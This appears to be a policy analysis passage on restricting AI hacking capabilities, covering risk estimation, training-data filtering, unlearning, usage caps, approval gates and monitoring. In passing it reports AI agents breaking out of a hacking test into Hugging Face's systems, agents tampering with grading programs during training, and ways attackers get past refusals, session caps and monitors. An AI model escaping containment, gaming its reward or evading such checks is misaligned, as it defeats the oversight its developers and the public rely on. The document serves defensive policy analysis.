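Suppose also that an attack on Tarn succeeds 10% of the time with a capable model and 1% of the time otherwise. The test result raises the estimated chance of success from 3.7% to 6.9%. If Tarn then hires people to monitor its network at night and this halves both success rates, the estimate falls to about 3.5%. With a risk threshold of 5%, the test result would put the model above the threshold and the monitoring would bring it back below, even though the model itself hadn't changed.

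The network also helps account for overlapping evidence. If the model passes a second, independent test of the same quality, the chance that it is capable rises from 66% to about 90%, but the chance should stay at 66% if the second test only repeats the first one's questions. A developer who lists ten high scores without examining how they are related can easily become too confident that the model is capable.

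The method's weakness is that people have to supply the numbers. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks may be sparse, and would fill the gaps with experts' estimates, weighted by how confident the experts are. Confident experts can still be wrong, as AISI was about Zero Energy. Attackers also change their methods in response to defences, so an accurate probability may become useless within months.

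The Berkeley team expects the first Bayesian networks to be small and to address narrow questions, and its case study deals with phishing, not autonomous intrusion. A network also cannot determine how much risk is acceptable; the 5% limit in the example came from outside the calculation. A network would have made OpenAI's reasoning about Astra easier to check, because OpenAI would have had to state how much each test counted, but it would still have had to use judgement.

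### Acting before there is proof

OpenAI strengthened its controls on Astra 25 days before it concluded that the model was Critical. It describes this as a general practice in its governance framework, writing that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence.

Taking precautions before a model is proven dangerous can be justified because unnecessary precautions may cost much less than failing to take necessary ones. Suppose precautions cost C whether or not the model is dangerous, and avert a loss of L if it is. They are worthwhile when p × L exceeds C, where p is the probability that the model is dangerous. If the precautions cost $50 million and would avert a loss of $5 billion, they are worthwhile at any probability above 1%. Waiting for proof would make sense only if the precautions cost nearly as much as the loss they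 would avert.

Proof is also slow and sometimes dangerous to obtain, because a developer can only demonstrate that a model can break into many hardened systems by letting it do so. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test compromised Hugging Face's systems. Astra was not involved, but the incident shows why a developer needs security in place before the tests are finished.

C is easy to underestimate because part of it falls on defenders. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate security work. If a safeguard delays the repair of a serious flaw by a month, the people who run the flawed software are exposed for an extra month, and the developer's accounts don't include that harm.

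The "cannot rule out" standard is also easy to meet, and it gets easier as models improve. Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Rather than rely on that judgement alone, it published a report on the model's sabotage risk, which its policy would have required only if the model had crossed the threshold. If developers can never rule out that a new model has crossed a threshold, the standard no longer distinguishes dangerous models from the rest.

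Precautions should match the strength of the evidence. Isolating a model, monitoring it and pausing a few experiments take little effort and are easy to reverse, so a modest suspicion is enough to justify them. Withholding a useful tool from defenders for months does much more harm and needs better evidence. OpenAI roughly followed this order with Astra. Its timing would be easier to judge if it had also stated how likely it thought Critical was on August 7, since "cannot rule out" could mean anything from 2% to 90%.

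## What it means to restrict a capability

A restriction is a measure that makes a capability harder for some people to obtain or use, though not necessarily impossible. Once a developer decides that a model needs precautions, it has to choose what to withhold and from whom. It might train the model to refuse some kinds of work, remove the model's tools, or offer the model only to approved customers.

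### Four tests

A filter that blocks requests to write exploits should be selective, sparing legitimate uses. This is difficult because a penetration tester and an attacker may send identical requests. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and break it into two ratios. The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio is the fraction of misuse a measure prevents divided by the fraction of legitimate use it prevents. If the product of the two ratios is greater than 1, the harm the measure prevents exceeds the value it destroys.

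When most users are honest, a few more false alarms can change whether a developer should keep a filter. Suppose the filter prevents 80% of the harm from misuse and blocks 5% of the legitimate value, which gives a Targetedness Ratio of 16. If the legitimate value is ten times the harm, the Value Ratio is 0.1 and the product of the two ratios is 1.6. That is above 1, so the developer should keep the filter. If the filter blocked 10% of the legitimate value instead, the product would be 0.8 and the developer should drop it.

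The filter should also be effective, measured by how much it reduces the success rate of whole attacks rather than single requests. This depends partly on whether the agent can retry failed steps. Suppose the filter cuts an agent's success rate on each attempt at a step from 95% to 90%. The chance of completing a 32-step attack then falls from 19% to 3% without retries, but only from 92% to 72% with one retry per step.

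A restriction may also fail to reach the attackers who matter. A filter on a closed model doesn't affect somebody who runs an open-weight model at home. It might stop nine in ten would-be attackers and miss the one who would have done most of the damage. Which attackers matter depends on the harm. An online shop has most to fear from criminals who attack thousands of sites, while Tarn's drawings might attract a spy with a government's budget.

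Finally, a restriction has to last long enough to be useful. Six months may be plenty if defenders use the time to repair their systems, but otherwise the restriction only postpones the attack.

### Two senses of "independent"

Skill, autonomy and tool access could be independent of one another in two senses. A component is separable if a developer can remove it without damaging the others, and decisive if removing it alone is enough to stop the attack.

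Tool access is often separable but not decisive. A provider can disconnect a model from a network scanner in an afternoon without affecting what the model knows or how well it keeps to its goal. But an attacker with a separate harness can connect another scanner. General programming ability is harder to separate but more likely to be decisive. A model that can't read code is very unlikely to find a new flaw in the software of Tarn's gateway, so removing the ability might well stop an attack that depends on one. It would also make the model useless to programmers, and probably worse at keeping track of long technical tasks.

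A developer may be able to separate a component from a model's other abilities but be unable to restrict it selectively, that is, only for attackers. For example, a training method that removed the ability to write exploits and left every other ability intact would deny that ability to penetration testers as well as attackers.

### The hopeful argument

The case for withholding a single component has three premises and a conclusion:

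1. An autonomous attack needs offensive skill, autonomy and tool access.
2. Developers or governments can keep at least one of these from attackers.
3. Nothing else can take that component's place.
4. Withholding it therefore prevents the attack.

The argument is valid only if premises 2 and 3 are about the same component. If tool access were the only component anyone could withhold, and skill the only one nothing could replace, each premise would be true of a different component, but attackers would replace the tool access and go ahead. The conclusion also applies only to AI-enabled attacks, because a skilled human team could still attack without AI.

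We can test premise 1 by imagining a persistent agent that has every tool a penetration tester uses but little skill. It can scan networks, run published exploits and try stolen passwords all night, but it can't find a new flaw or adapt an exploit that doesn't work. It fails against a well-maintained network however long it runs, but it may get into Tarn's network on the first evening because Tarn hasn't installed the update for its gateway. Other attackers don't need an exploit because they can buy access to a network that somebody has already entered. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), a summary of the annual data breach study by the telecoms company Verizon, describes brokers who sell this access, which lets ransomware gangs concentrate on moving around inside.

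Premise 1 is therefore true only if "skill" means enough skill for the target, and many targets require very little. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026) similarly argues, in economic terms, that an agent need not be an expert hacker if failed attempts cost the attacker almost nothing. They cost almost nothing for the hacker Fagerland watched.

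The test case for Premise 3 is different. It is a model as skilled as GPT-6.2 Astra that can only produce text, so a person has to copy each command into a terminal and paste the result back. If an attack on Tarn takes 2,000 commands and each exchange takes 30 seconds, the copying takes about 17 hours, which a spy would readily accept. Attacking 1,200 online shops this way would take 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work for one person. Human labour can replace tool access in an attack on one company, but not in a mass campaign.

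Even that is probably too optimistic, because anyone who can program would soon write a script to do the copying, and that script would be a simple harness. It is hard to withhold tool access from someone who already has the model's output and a computer. Other substitutions, such as putting known exploits into the harness, also weaken premise 3 for skill, except when the attack requires a new zero-day.

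Premise 2 applies to all suppliers together. If four developers withhold a capability and a fifth sells it, an attacker can buy it from the fifth. One developer can therefore make its own model safe to offer without making premise 2 true.

### Slower, dearer or rarer attacks

If a premise fails, the restriction won't prevent the attack, but it may still be worth having. Discussing AI systems that could design toxic chemicals, Anderljung and Hazell argue that some people could get around a restriction by training their own models, but that reducing the number of people able to cause harm is still desirable.

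Cost matters most to attackers who want a profit. An attempt pays if p × V exceeds c, where p is the chance of success, V is what a success is worth to the attacker and c is the cost of trying. The hacker who attacked online shops spent $4 per attempt and succeeded once in twelve attempts, so attacking a site paid if a success was worth more than $48. A restriction that raised the cost to $40 would raise this break-even point to $480. A restriction that cut the success rate to a tenth of its previous level, at the same cost, would also raise it to $480, and would reduce the number of victims among those 1,200 sites from about 100 to 10. Either change would matter little to a spy who values Tarn's drawings at several million dollars.

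Making attacks more expensive therefore protects the least valuable targets best. This is a real benefit, since small companies far outnumber high-value targets such as submarine valve designs, but a developer mainly worried about attacks by states should expect much less from it.

Slowing attackers down helps only if defenders use the extra time well. But defenders want the same capabilities as attackers, so restricting those capabilities can slow defenders down too.

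### Teaching agents to hack

Zhuo and colleagues think developers are wrong to concentrate on keeping models harmless. They argue that a sophisticated attack used to take so much work from scarce experts that attackers either focused on a few valuable targets or used crude automated tools on everybody. Defenders could assume that nobody would tailor an attack to a small firm. That assumption no longer holds, because AI agents can tailor attacks with little expert work.

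They then argue that none of the usual safeguards will stop attacks by AI agents. A model trained without examples of exploits can still devise one by reasoning. Refusal training and output filters work poorly against attacks made up of harmless-looking steps, and access controls stop working once someone publishes or steals a comparable model. They conclude that attacks by agents are inevitable, so defenders should build offensive agents first and learn from them.

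One proposal has three steps. Researchers would first build tests that cover the whole course of an attack. They would then train agents on realistic networks, where an exploit visibly works or fails, instead of relying on fixed instructions written by experts. Finally, they would confine these agents to audited ranges, log every action, and use the agents' discoveries to train separate defensive agents that are safe to release.

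Zhuo and colleagues also consider three objections. The first is that good hacking agents are hard to train, because records of real attacks are scarce and most models are unfamiliar with security tools. They agree that this is difficult, and add that ensuring only responsible people use such agents would be harder still. The second is that criminals may avoid unreliable AI. Zhuo and colleagues reply that attackers have always adopted imperfect tools once those tools lowered costs. The third is that AI progress may stall, to which they answer that existing models already strain defences. Events since February have largely settled these disputes in the paper's favour, although general-purpose models became expert hackers without the dedicated training it recommends.

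The paper's own remedy is less convincing. Its plan to confine offensive agents to audited ranges is an access restriction of the kind the paper predicts will fail when models leak. Containment can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke out of a hacking test and into Hugging Face's systems. A "defensive-only" agent has to understand flaws well enough to repair them without being able to exploit them, which assumes that the two abilities can be separated.

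The paper's conclusion that attacks are inevitable also needs more support than the fact that each safeguard can fail. Some attacks are inevitable, but their number still depends on how many people can get past the safeguards. The paper's hypothetical attacker is technically sophisticated and short of labour. A filter that fails against this person might still stop a novice.

Giving everybody the same abilities may help attackers sooner than defenders, because an attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender has to repair the flaw without breaking anything that depends on the software, then get the repair onto every machine. This may be the most serious problem, and none of the three objections covers it. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) expected attackers to gain more in the short term, but thought a coordinated effort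 could eventually give defenders the advantage. The two positions are compatible, and Wenbo Guo is an author of both papers.

*Cybersecurity AI* offers a counterexample from live contests in which AI agents attacked one another's systems and defended their own. When defenders had to keep their services running, the success rates of attack and defence did not differ by a statistically significant amount. This suggests that attackers have no automatic advantage. But each defending agent controlled the machine it was repairing, whereas a software company has to wait for thousands of customers like Tarn to install its update.

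### Finding flaws and fixing them

Anderljung and Hazell consider capability restrictions a blunt tool, easier to justify where later measures, such as repairing software flaws, can't do enough. Several sets of figures from 2026 show how well these repairs are going.

In April, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. Anthropic has also used its models to search for vulnerabilities in open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and volunteers often maintain. It publishes a running count on its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

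| Open-source findings by November 2, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, so some of those may be false alarms. The security company VulnCheck found that Anthropic's public ledger of findings had grown from 2,736 entries to 7,349 in the eight weeks before the count, so maintainers had probably had little time to respond to many of the reports.

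VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports a much lower figure, 217 fixes, only 15 of them since September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that the ledger marks 217 findings as "fixed", whereas the figure of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number is the better measure of repairs. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its harsh tone.

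VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is stronger. The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 of Anthropic's reports. It rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports much better results from a test of Anthropic's scanning service, in which penetration testers examined 97 serious findings and judged only one invalid, though 11 were duplicates. Testers can accept a flaw as real when maintainers, who know what the software is for, would not count it as a vulnerability.

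Companies with paid staff have coped better. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that business customers had used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code.

The best evidence that defenders have gained comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), which compares 13 Glasswing members with Chinese technology firms that Anthropic bars from using its models. After the launch, the members' disclosures of flaws more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms', and the members took no longer to repair the flaws. The share of the members' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%.

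Much of the fall in the exploited share may be simple arithmetic, because the number of exploited flaws did not change. If a firm discloses twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number as before, the share halves. Mosk's findings are good evidence that the extra disclosures did not give attackers more victims, but weaker evidence that defenders removed flaws attackers would have used. VulnCheck's count is ambiguous in the same way. Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, which could be because the flaws were of little use or because defenders fixed them first.

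Mosk could see when a firm released a repair but not when anybody installed it, and installation is the slowest step for defenders. In Verizon's data, which ends in October 2025, organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a complete fix had risen from 32 days to 43. IT Brew's *By the numbers* quotes Alex Pinto, the lead author of Verizon's study, saying that patching faster is "impossible" at current volumes. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the credit rating company Moody's found a longer median of 87 days. Attackers are much quicker, judging by figures from the security company Rapid7 in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026).

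A mathematical model in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) helps explain why finding more flaws may not be enough. In one version of the model, defenders stay in control only if they both discover and patch flaws at rates higher than the growth rate of attackers' activity. If the discovery rate is 10, the patching rate is 3 and attackers' activity grows at 4, doubling the discovery rate doesn't help because patching is still too slow. With a fixed budget, defenders do best when they balance discovery and patching.

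On these figures, a restriction that slowed the search for new flaws would do open-source maintainers little harm for now, because outside firms have yet to review more than 31,000 of the candidates Anthropic already has. A restriction on writing exploits could harm them considerably. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, told Help Net Security that a working exploit lets an engineer verify a report right away. Exploit writing is the ability that AI developers most want to keep from attackers, but it would also speed up verification, one of the steps at which defenders are falling behind.

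## Restricting offensive skill through training

A developer can try to keep exploit writing from attackers by building a model that is bad at it. The developer then doesn't need to know who its users are. If it publishes the weights, everyone who downloads them gets the weaker model, including maintainers and penetration testers who would have used the skill for defence.

### Where a model learns to attack

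Developers train large models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words, mostly from the internet. This text includes security blogs, published exploits and accounts of past break-ins. Mid-training continues this with a smaller, more carefully chosen collection that often contains a lot of code and mathematics. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to success.

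A developer can filter the text in the first two stages. There is too much for people to read, so software has to decide what to remove, and it makes mistakes. Suppose a collection contains 10 million documents about software, 1% of which teach attack techniques. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly removes 2% of the rest will remove 95,000 documents that teach attacks and 198,000 harmless ones, and miss 5,000 that teach attacks. The harmless documents it removes will tend to be those that most resemble attack material, such as bug reports and explanations of security updates, which teach a model to write safe code.

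Leaving security tasks out of reinforcement learning deprives a model of practice but not of knowledge. That practice could matter a good deal, because a computer can check whether an exploit worked, which makes exploit writing well suited to this kind of training. But an agent can also practise breaking rules on ordinary tasks. If tampering with the program that grades its code earns a reward, training will strengthen the tampering. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two precautions that reduce this risk: limits on what agents could reach over the network during training, and a second model that could reject an apparent success before it earned a reward.

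Unlearning comes later. The developer takes a trained model and adjusts its weights to damage particular knowledge.

Unlike all of these methods, refusal training leaves the skill in place. A model trained to refuse to write an exploit for Tarn's gateway may still be able to write one, and an attacker who disguises the request, as GTG-1002 did by posing as a security firm, may get it. A disguise would not work on a model that lacked the skill. When the security-testing company Gray Swan set an automated attacker against Beam's refusals, single attempts to get help with hacking rarely worked, but a persistent search could get past the refusals in most scenarios.

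But a company can relax a model's refusals for Tarn's penetration tester. If the model lacked the skill, the company would have to train another model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot made the most informative attempt so far when it tried to remove some hacking ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. The Indian Express reported that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and the reinforcement-learning environments but kept general coding skills. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* adds that the removed text came from mid-training, where security content was mixed in with other data. Neither account mentions pretraining, so the model had probably already been trained on a good deal of text about hacking.

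Moonshot compared the model with a similar version that lacked these measures on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) gives the predecessor's score.

| Model | Score on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Predecessor | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, cyber material removed | 81.0% |
| Similar version, nothing removed | 90.5% |

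The removal lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points. Unless the test was very small, this drop is probably not due to chance. If two equally good models each tried 100 tasks once, a gap this large would appear only about 5% of the time.

But the cut was much smaller than the gain from one model to the next. The score rose by 48 points with the removal and would have risen by 57.5 without it, so Moonshot's measures cancelled about a sixth of the gain. Percentage points understate the cut somewhat, because a score of 90.5% has little room to rise, and the removal doubled the share of the test that the model failed. In log-odds, a scale that gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%, the measures cancelled about 27% of the gain. If hacking ability rose steadily between the two models, the removal set it back by between a sixth and a little over a quarter of the time between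 them.

How much this would hinder an attacker depends on the attack. Suppose the two scores were the chances of breaking into a typical online shop. A criminal who moves on after each failure would need only about 12% more attempts per success with the restricted model. If the scores were instead the chances of getting through each step of a 32-step attack, with one retry per step, the chance of completing the attack would fall from 75% to 31%. The second calculation overstates the restriction's effect, because many of the steps involve stolen passwords and searches for files, and removing material about software flaws probably does little to an agent's performance on those.

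Moonshot's results are also good evidence that hacking ability is a by-product of general progress. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 48 points more than its predecessor even though Moonshot had removed the security material it found in two stages of training. However, the model's pretraining data weakens this evidence.

The predecessor may also have been unusually weak. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained the earlier Kimi K3 largely on answers from Claude. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have contained few examples of advanced hacking. This is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, Anthropic's blocking accidentally limited Kimi K3's hacking skill, and some of the 48 points came from the removal of that limit rather than from general progress.

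Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is much less demanding than making the model harmless, because a model can meet the aim as long as some other model is better at hacking. That better model may be a closed one whose provider can watch for misuse. Moonshot may also have had a legal motive. A week earlier, China had proposed a ban on exporting AI technology for generating malware, along with restrictions on AI tools that find vulnerabilities.

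Moonshot also argued that open weights help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention, but those organisations also receive the weakened version. Anderljung and Hazell's ratios can help judge whether removing a skill is worthwhile. If we count only uses of that skill, removing it weakens attackers and defenders about equally, so the Targetedness Ratio is about 1. The removal is then worthwhile only if attackers would do more harm with the skill than defenders would do good with it. Checking customers' identities can be worthwhile at a lower ratio of harm to benefit because it can spare most defenders.

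### Beam

Reflection AI published the weights of Beam, its first open-weight model, in November 2026. The company says it excluded collections of exploits, malware source code and practical guidance on running attacks from the training data. But the pretraining filters listed in its report cover duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and the company leaves filters for individual harms to future models. The exclusion may therefore have applied mainly to later stages of training.

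In Irregular's outside test, Beam succeeded at 43% to 60% of individual tasks, depending on the category, and did not complete any CyScenarioBench scenarios. Reflection AI also ran 50 of Irregular's challenges itself. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, but did not solve the only expert one.

Reflection AI's safety tests compare Beam with other developers' models, not with an unfiltered Beam, so it is hard to tell how much the exclusion contributed to these results. A 501-billion-parameter model might have failed the long scenarios even without the exclusion, and Reflection AI acknowledges that its harness, which it had not tuned for security work, may have lowered the score.

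Refusals also make Beam's results harder to interpret. Reflection AI trained Beam to refuse requests for help with attacks, and a challenge counts as solved only if the model produces the flag, so a refusal is scored as a failure. Most of the models in the comparison solved all or nearly all of the easy challenges, but Beam missed five of them and still solved the second-highest number of hard ones. Gaps in routine knowledge could explain this, as could refusals of requests that looked obviously like hacking. For a biology test, Reflection AI reported Beam's accuracy both with refusals included (37.9%) and with them left out (39.8%). Scoring the hacking challenges both ways would help distinguish inability from refusal.

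Beam still had a good deal of skill despite the exclusion. It did better on the 50 challenges than every other Western open-weight model in the comparison, though not as well as the leading open-weight models. Reflection AI had trained it intensively on software engineering and command-line use, which are both useful for attacks.

### Selective reduction in Claude

When Anthropic announced *Claude Opus 4.7*, a closed model, in April 2026, it said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training, meaning to reduce them relative to its other abilities. The announcement doesn't describe the method or give any results. Anthropic also released the model with software that blocks high-risk requests, so it was not relying on training alone.

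The results are compatible with success but don't establish it. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi read Anthropic's documentation as putting the model's cyber ability at about the level of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that the model's score on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, rose from 53.4% to 64.3%. But two skills can improve at different rates without anyone trying to hold one back, and measuring how much of the difference the experiment caused would require a version of Opus 4.7 trained without it.

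Claude Opus 5 provides more suggestive evidence that training can restrict offensive skill. It matches or beats Anthropic's larger Mythos 5 on some evaluations, and agentic coding is among its biggest gains. Yet thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, reports that it is weaker at cyber offence, partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. If that is the main reason, a developer can build a model that is excellent at programming but noticeably worse at hacking. The weakness may instead arise because hacking depends more on a model's size than most work does. Opus 5 is probably smaller than Fable 5, another of Anthropic's most capable models, since it costs half as much to use.

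### Unlearning

Filtering has to happen before or during training, and repeating training is expensive. Unlearning can cost much less because it starts from a finished model. The developer adjusts the weights until the model does badly on material chosen for it to forget and about as well as before on material chosen for it to keep.

Researchers have often measured the result with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a 2024 set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Reflection AI, which used the chemistry questions on Beam, cautions that they test background knowledge, not whether a model can use it in a task with many steps. This limitation is even bigger for hacking, because a model that fails a question about a well-known type of flaw might still find an example by running a program and watching where it crashes. Forgetting facts about exploits also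 wouldn't necessarily make an agent less reliable over long operations, and Irregular sees that reliability as the best closed models' main advantage.

A low score after unlearning can mean that the knowledge is gone or only that it is harder to retrieve. A tester can distinguish the two by giving a small amount of security training to the unlearned model and to a similar model that never saw the material. If the unlearned model improves much faster, most of the knowledge was still there.

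Even if unlearning truly erased a skill, someone could teach it to the model again. *CT0* (2026) reports that a small model with security training scored 21.1% on the subtasks of Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, compared with 7.6% for the general-purpose Qwen3.5 model of the same size. Neither model had undergone unlearning, so the comparison doesn't show how quickly a removed skill returns. Size made a bigger difference than training, as the largest security model in the comparison scored 56.1%.

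### Why hacking is hard to separate from programming

A model can write good software without knowing how to grow a biological virus. Most of the knowledge needed to grow one is in a specialist literature that a developer can identify and leave out of the training data. A model that lacks this knowledge can't easily rediscover it, because that takes a laboratory.

Neither is true of software flaws. A textbook that explains why a program must check the length of its input also explains what can go wrong without the check. A security update shows how to repair a flaw, and anyone who compares the code before and after can learn where the flaw was. A programming agent also needs no separate laboratory. It can run the software, try an unusual input, see what happens and revise its guess, as the Astra models did on Zero Energy.

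Attackers can most easily restore the material that a filter removes most cleanly, such as the details of a published flaw. They can put those details in a prompt or a harness, or an agent with a browser can look them up, as Claude did with the manufacturer's documentation in Monterrey. A prompt cannot supply the ability to reason about unfamiliar code, but a filter leaves that ability largely intact because programmers need it.

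Still, the two skills don't fully overlap. The earlier Kimi K3 did well on general tests, but TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it scored only 32% on ExploitBench. It failed to run its own code through the browser component in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models in the comparison did so in 20 on average. Turning a known flaw in a heavily defended program into a working attack evidently requires some ability that a good programming model may lack.

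The most likely explanation is that a model learns the more basic skills, such as noticing a bug and making a program crash, as it learns to program, while the hardest exploits depend more on practice that a developer can withhold. If so, restricting training would help the makers of browsers and operating systems most. It would do little for Tarn, whose gateway has a published flaw and perhaps a published exploit.

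### An experiment with four models

Moonshot changed the text and the practice tasks together, so its result can't show which mattered more. To separate their effects, a developer could train four versions of a model from the beginning: one with all the security material, one without the text, one without the tasks and one without either. The developer would replace whatever it removed with the same amount of other programming material, so that every version got the same amount of training.

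Suppose removing the text alone lowered a model's score on a hacking test by 2 points, removing the tasks alone lowered it by 3, and removing both lowered it by 12. The text and the tasks would then largely be substitutes, and a developer who removed only one would gain very little. If removing both lowered the score by 5 points instead, the effects would add up, and the developer could choose whichever removal did less damage to the model's programming skill.

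Researchers should also test all four versions on programming, including repairing flaws, because a filter that weakened the ability to repair flaws would harm defenders most. They should then repeat the hacking test, giving each version a browser and a library of security references. If the filtered versions no longer scored lower, the filter would have removed only facts that an attacker could supply.

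The developer could test whether hacking is harder to separate than other subjects by repeating the experiment with virology. It would measure how much general biology a model loses for each point it loses in virology, then compare that with how much programming a model loses for each point it loses in hacking.

Training four frontier models from scratch would be extremely expensive. Using small models would cost less, but it could make filtering look more effective than it would be on the models that most need restricting. A small model that has never read about a type of flaw may be unable to work it out, while a much more capable one can.

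## Restricting autonomy and tools

If a developer can't remove much offensive skill without making a model worse at programming, it can instead limit how long the model works by itself or what software the model can access. Most of these limits need no retraining, and a company can set them differently for each customer.

### Limits on time, tokens and parallel agents

The simplest limits end an agent's session after a set number of hours or tokens, or cap how many agents a customer may run at once. The provider of a closed model can cap tokens and simultaneous requests because they all pass through its servers. Whoever runs the harness can also set a time limit, but an attacker with their own harness has no reason to. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, nobody else can impose any of these limits.

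A cap of 50 million tokens per session would have cut off at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. But a harness can save an agent's notes and pass them to a new session. If an attacker splits a 15-hour intrusion into eight sessions and each handover works 95% of the time, all seven handovers succeed about 70% of the time. The cap would then prevent about 30% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and the attacker could reduce that share by repeating failed handovers. The provider could count tokens by account instead of by session, but the attacker could get around that limit by opening a second account.

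A cap on parallel agents most hinders attackers who want many victims. The hacker who went after more than 1,200 online shops needed about 23 hours for a typical successful break-in. If every attempt took that long, the campaign would need about 27,600 hours of agents' work. Cutting the number of parallel agents from a hundred to ten would lengthen the campaign from under 12 days to almost four months. The cap would not protect Tarn from a spy, who needs only one agent.

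Honest customers run into these limits too. A company that has an agent rewrite an old program over a weekend may need as many uninterrupted hours as an intruder. How much this matters depends on how much of a model's legitimate value comes from long sessions. Suppose a token cap prevents half of the harm from misuse. Anderljung and Hazell's Targetedness Ratio is an excellent 25 if the sessions the cap cuts off supply 2% of that value, but only 1.7 if they supply 30%. The lower ratio becomes more likely as more customers hand agents whole projects.

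### Asking a person first

Whoever runs the harness can make it ask a person for approval before it carries out a risky action, such as deleting files or logging in to another machine. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a mode called auto-review that reduces the number of these requests. A second model examines each tool call that needs special permission. If the call looks dangerous, this model blocks it or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran the second model on records of the July 2026 incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

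Requiring the user's approval protects people from an agent that exceeds its instructions, but not from a user who wants the attack and will approve it. GTG-1002's operators approved their agents' exploits themselves. To stop an attacker, someone other than the user has to review the agent's actions, and people can't do that at scale. If a provider's customers ran a million agents a day, and each agent raised one question that took two minutes to answer, the provider would need more than 4,000 full-time reviewers.

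Providers therefore rely on software to make most of these decisions. When the monitor on Astra pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may let the user review the action and continue. A task that reaches the model through the API, the connection that other companies' software uses, stops without that option. This stricter treatment applies equally to attackers who build their own harness and to businesses that have built one.

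Waiting for approval can also remove much of the benefit of an agent that works overnight. If Tarn's penetration tester starts an agent at six in the evening and it needs approval at eight, it may do nothing for twelve hours. The tester could approve whole categories of action in advance, but then nobody would review the individual actions.

### Detecting long-running agents

A provider can look for agents that send requests faster than a person could, or that run for days. Pace and volume helped Anthropic estimate how much of GTG-1002's work was automated. But a customer's programming agent can be just as fast and persistent, so a monitor also has to examine what the agent is doing.

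OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own models during training and testing. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and read the agent's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

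An hour is short compared with the 15 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took, so this system could interrupt a similar attack if it detected the attack early. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. If OpenAI passed this cost on to customers, a $168 run would cost about $200.

False alarms are probably a bigger problem for people who use long-running agents, because the chance of at least one rises with the length of the task. If a monitor had a hypothetical 0.5% chance of wrongly stopping honest work in each hour, it would interrupt 0.5% of one-hour tasks, 7% of 15-hour tasks and 39% of 100-hour tasks. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may wrongly slow or stop long-running agent tasks, including some that have no obvious connection with security.

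Detection restricts an agent only if somebody acts on it. On June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Staff traced it to a hacking test whose agents had used a shared service to exchange messages and as a route to other machines. The people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

### Could developers leave persistence out of training?

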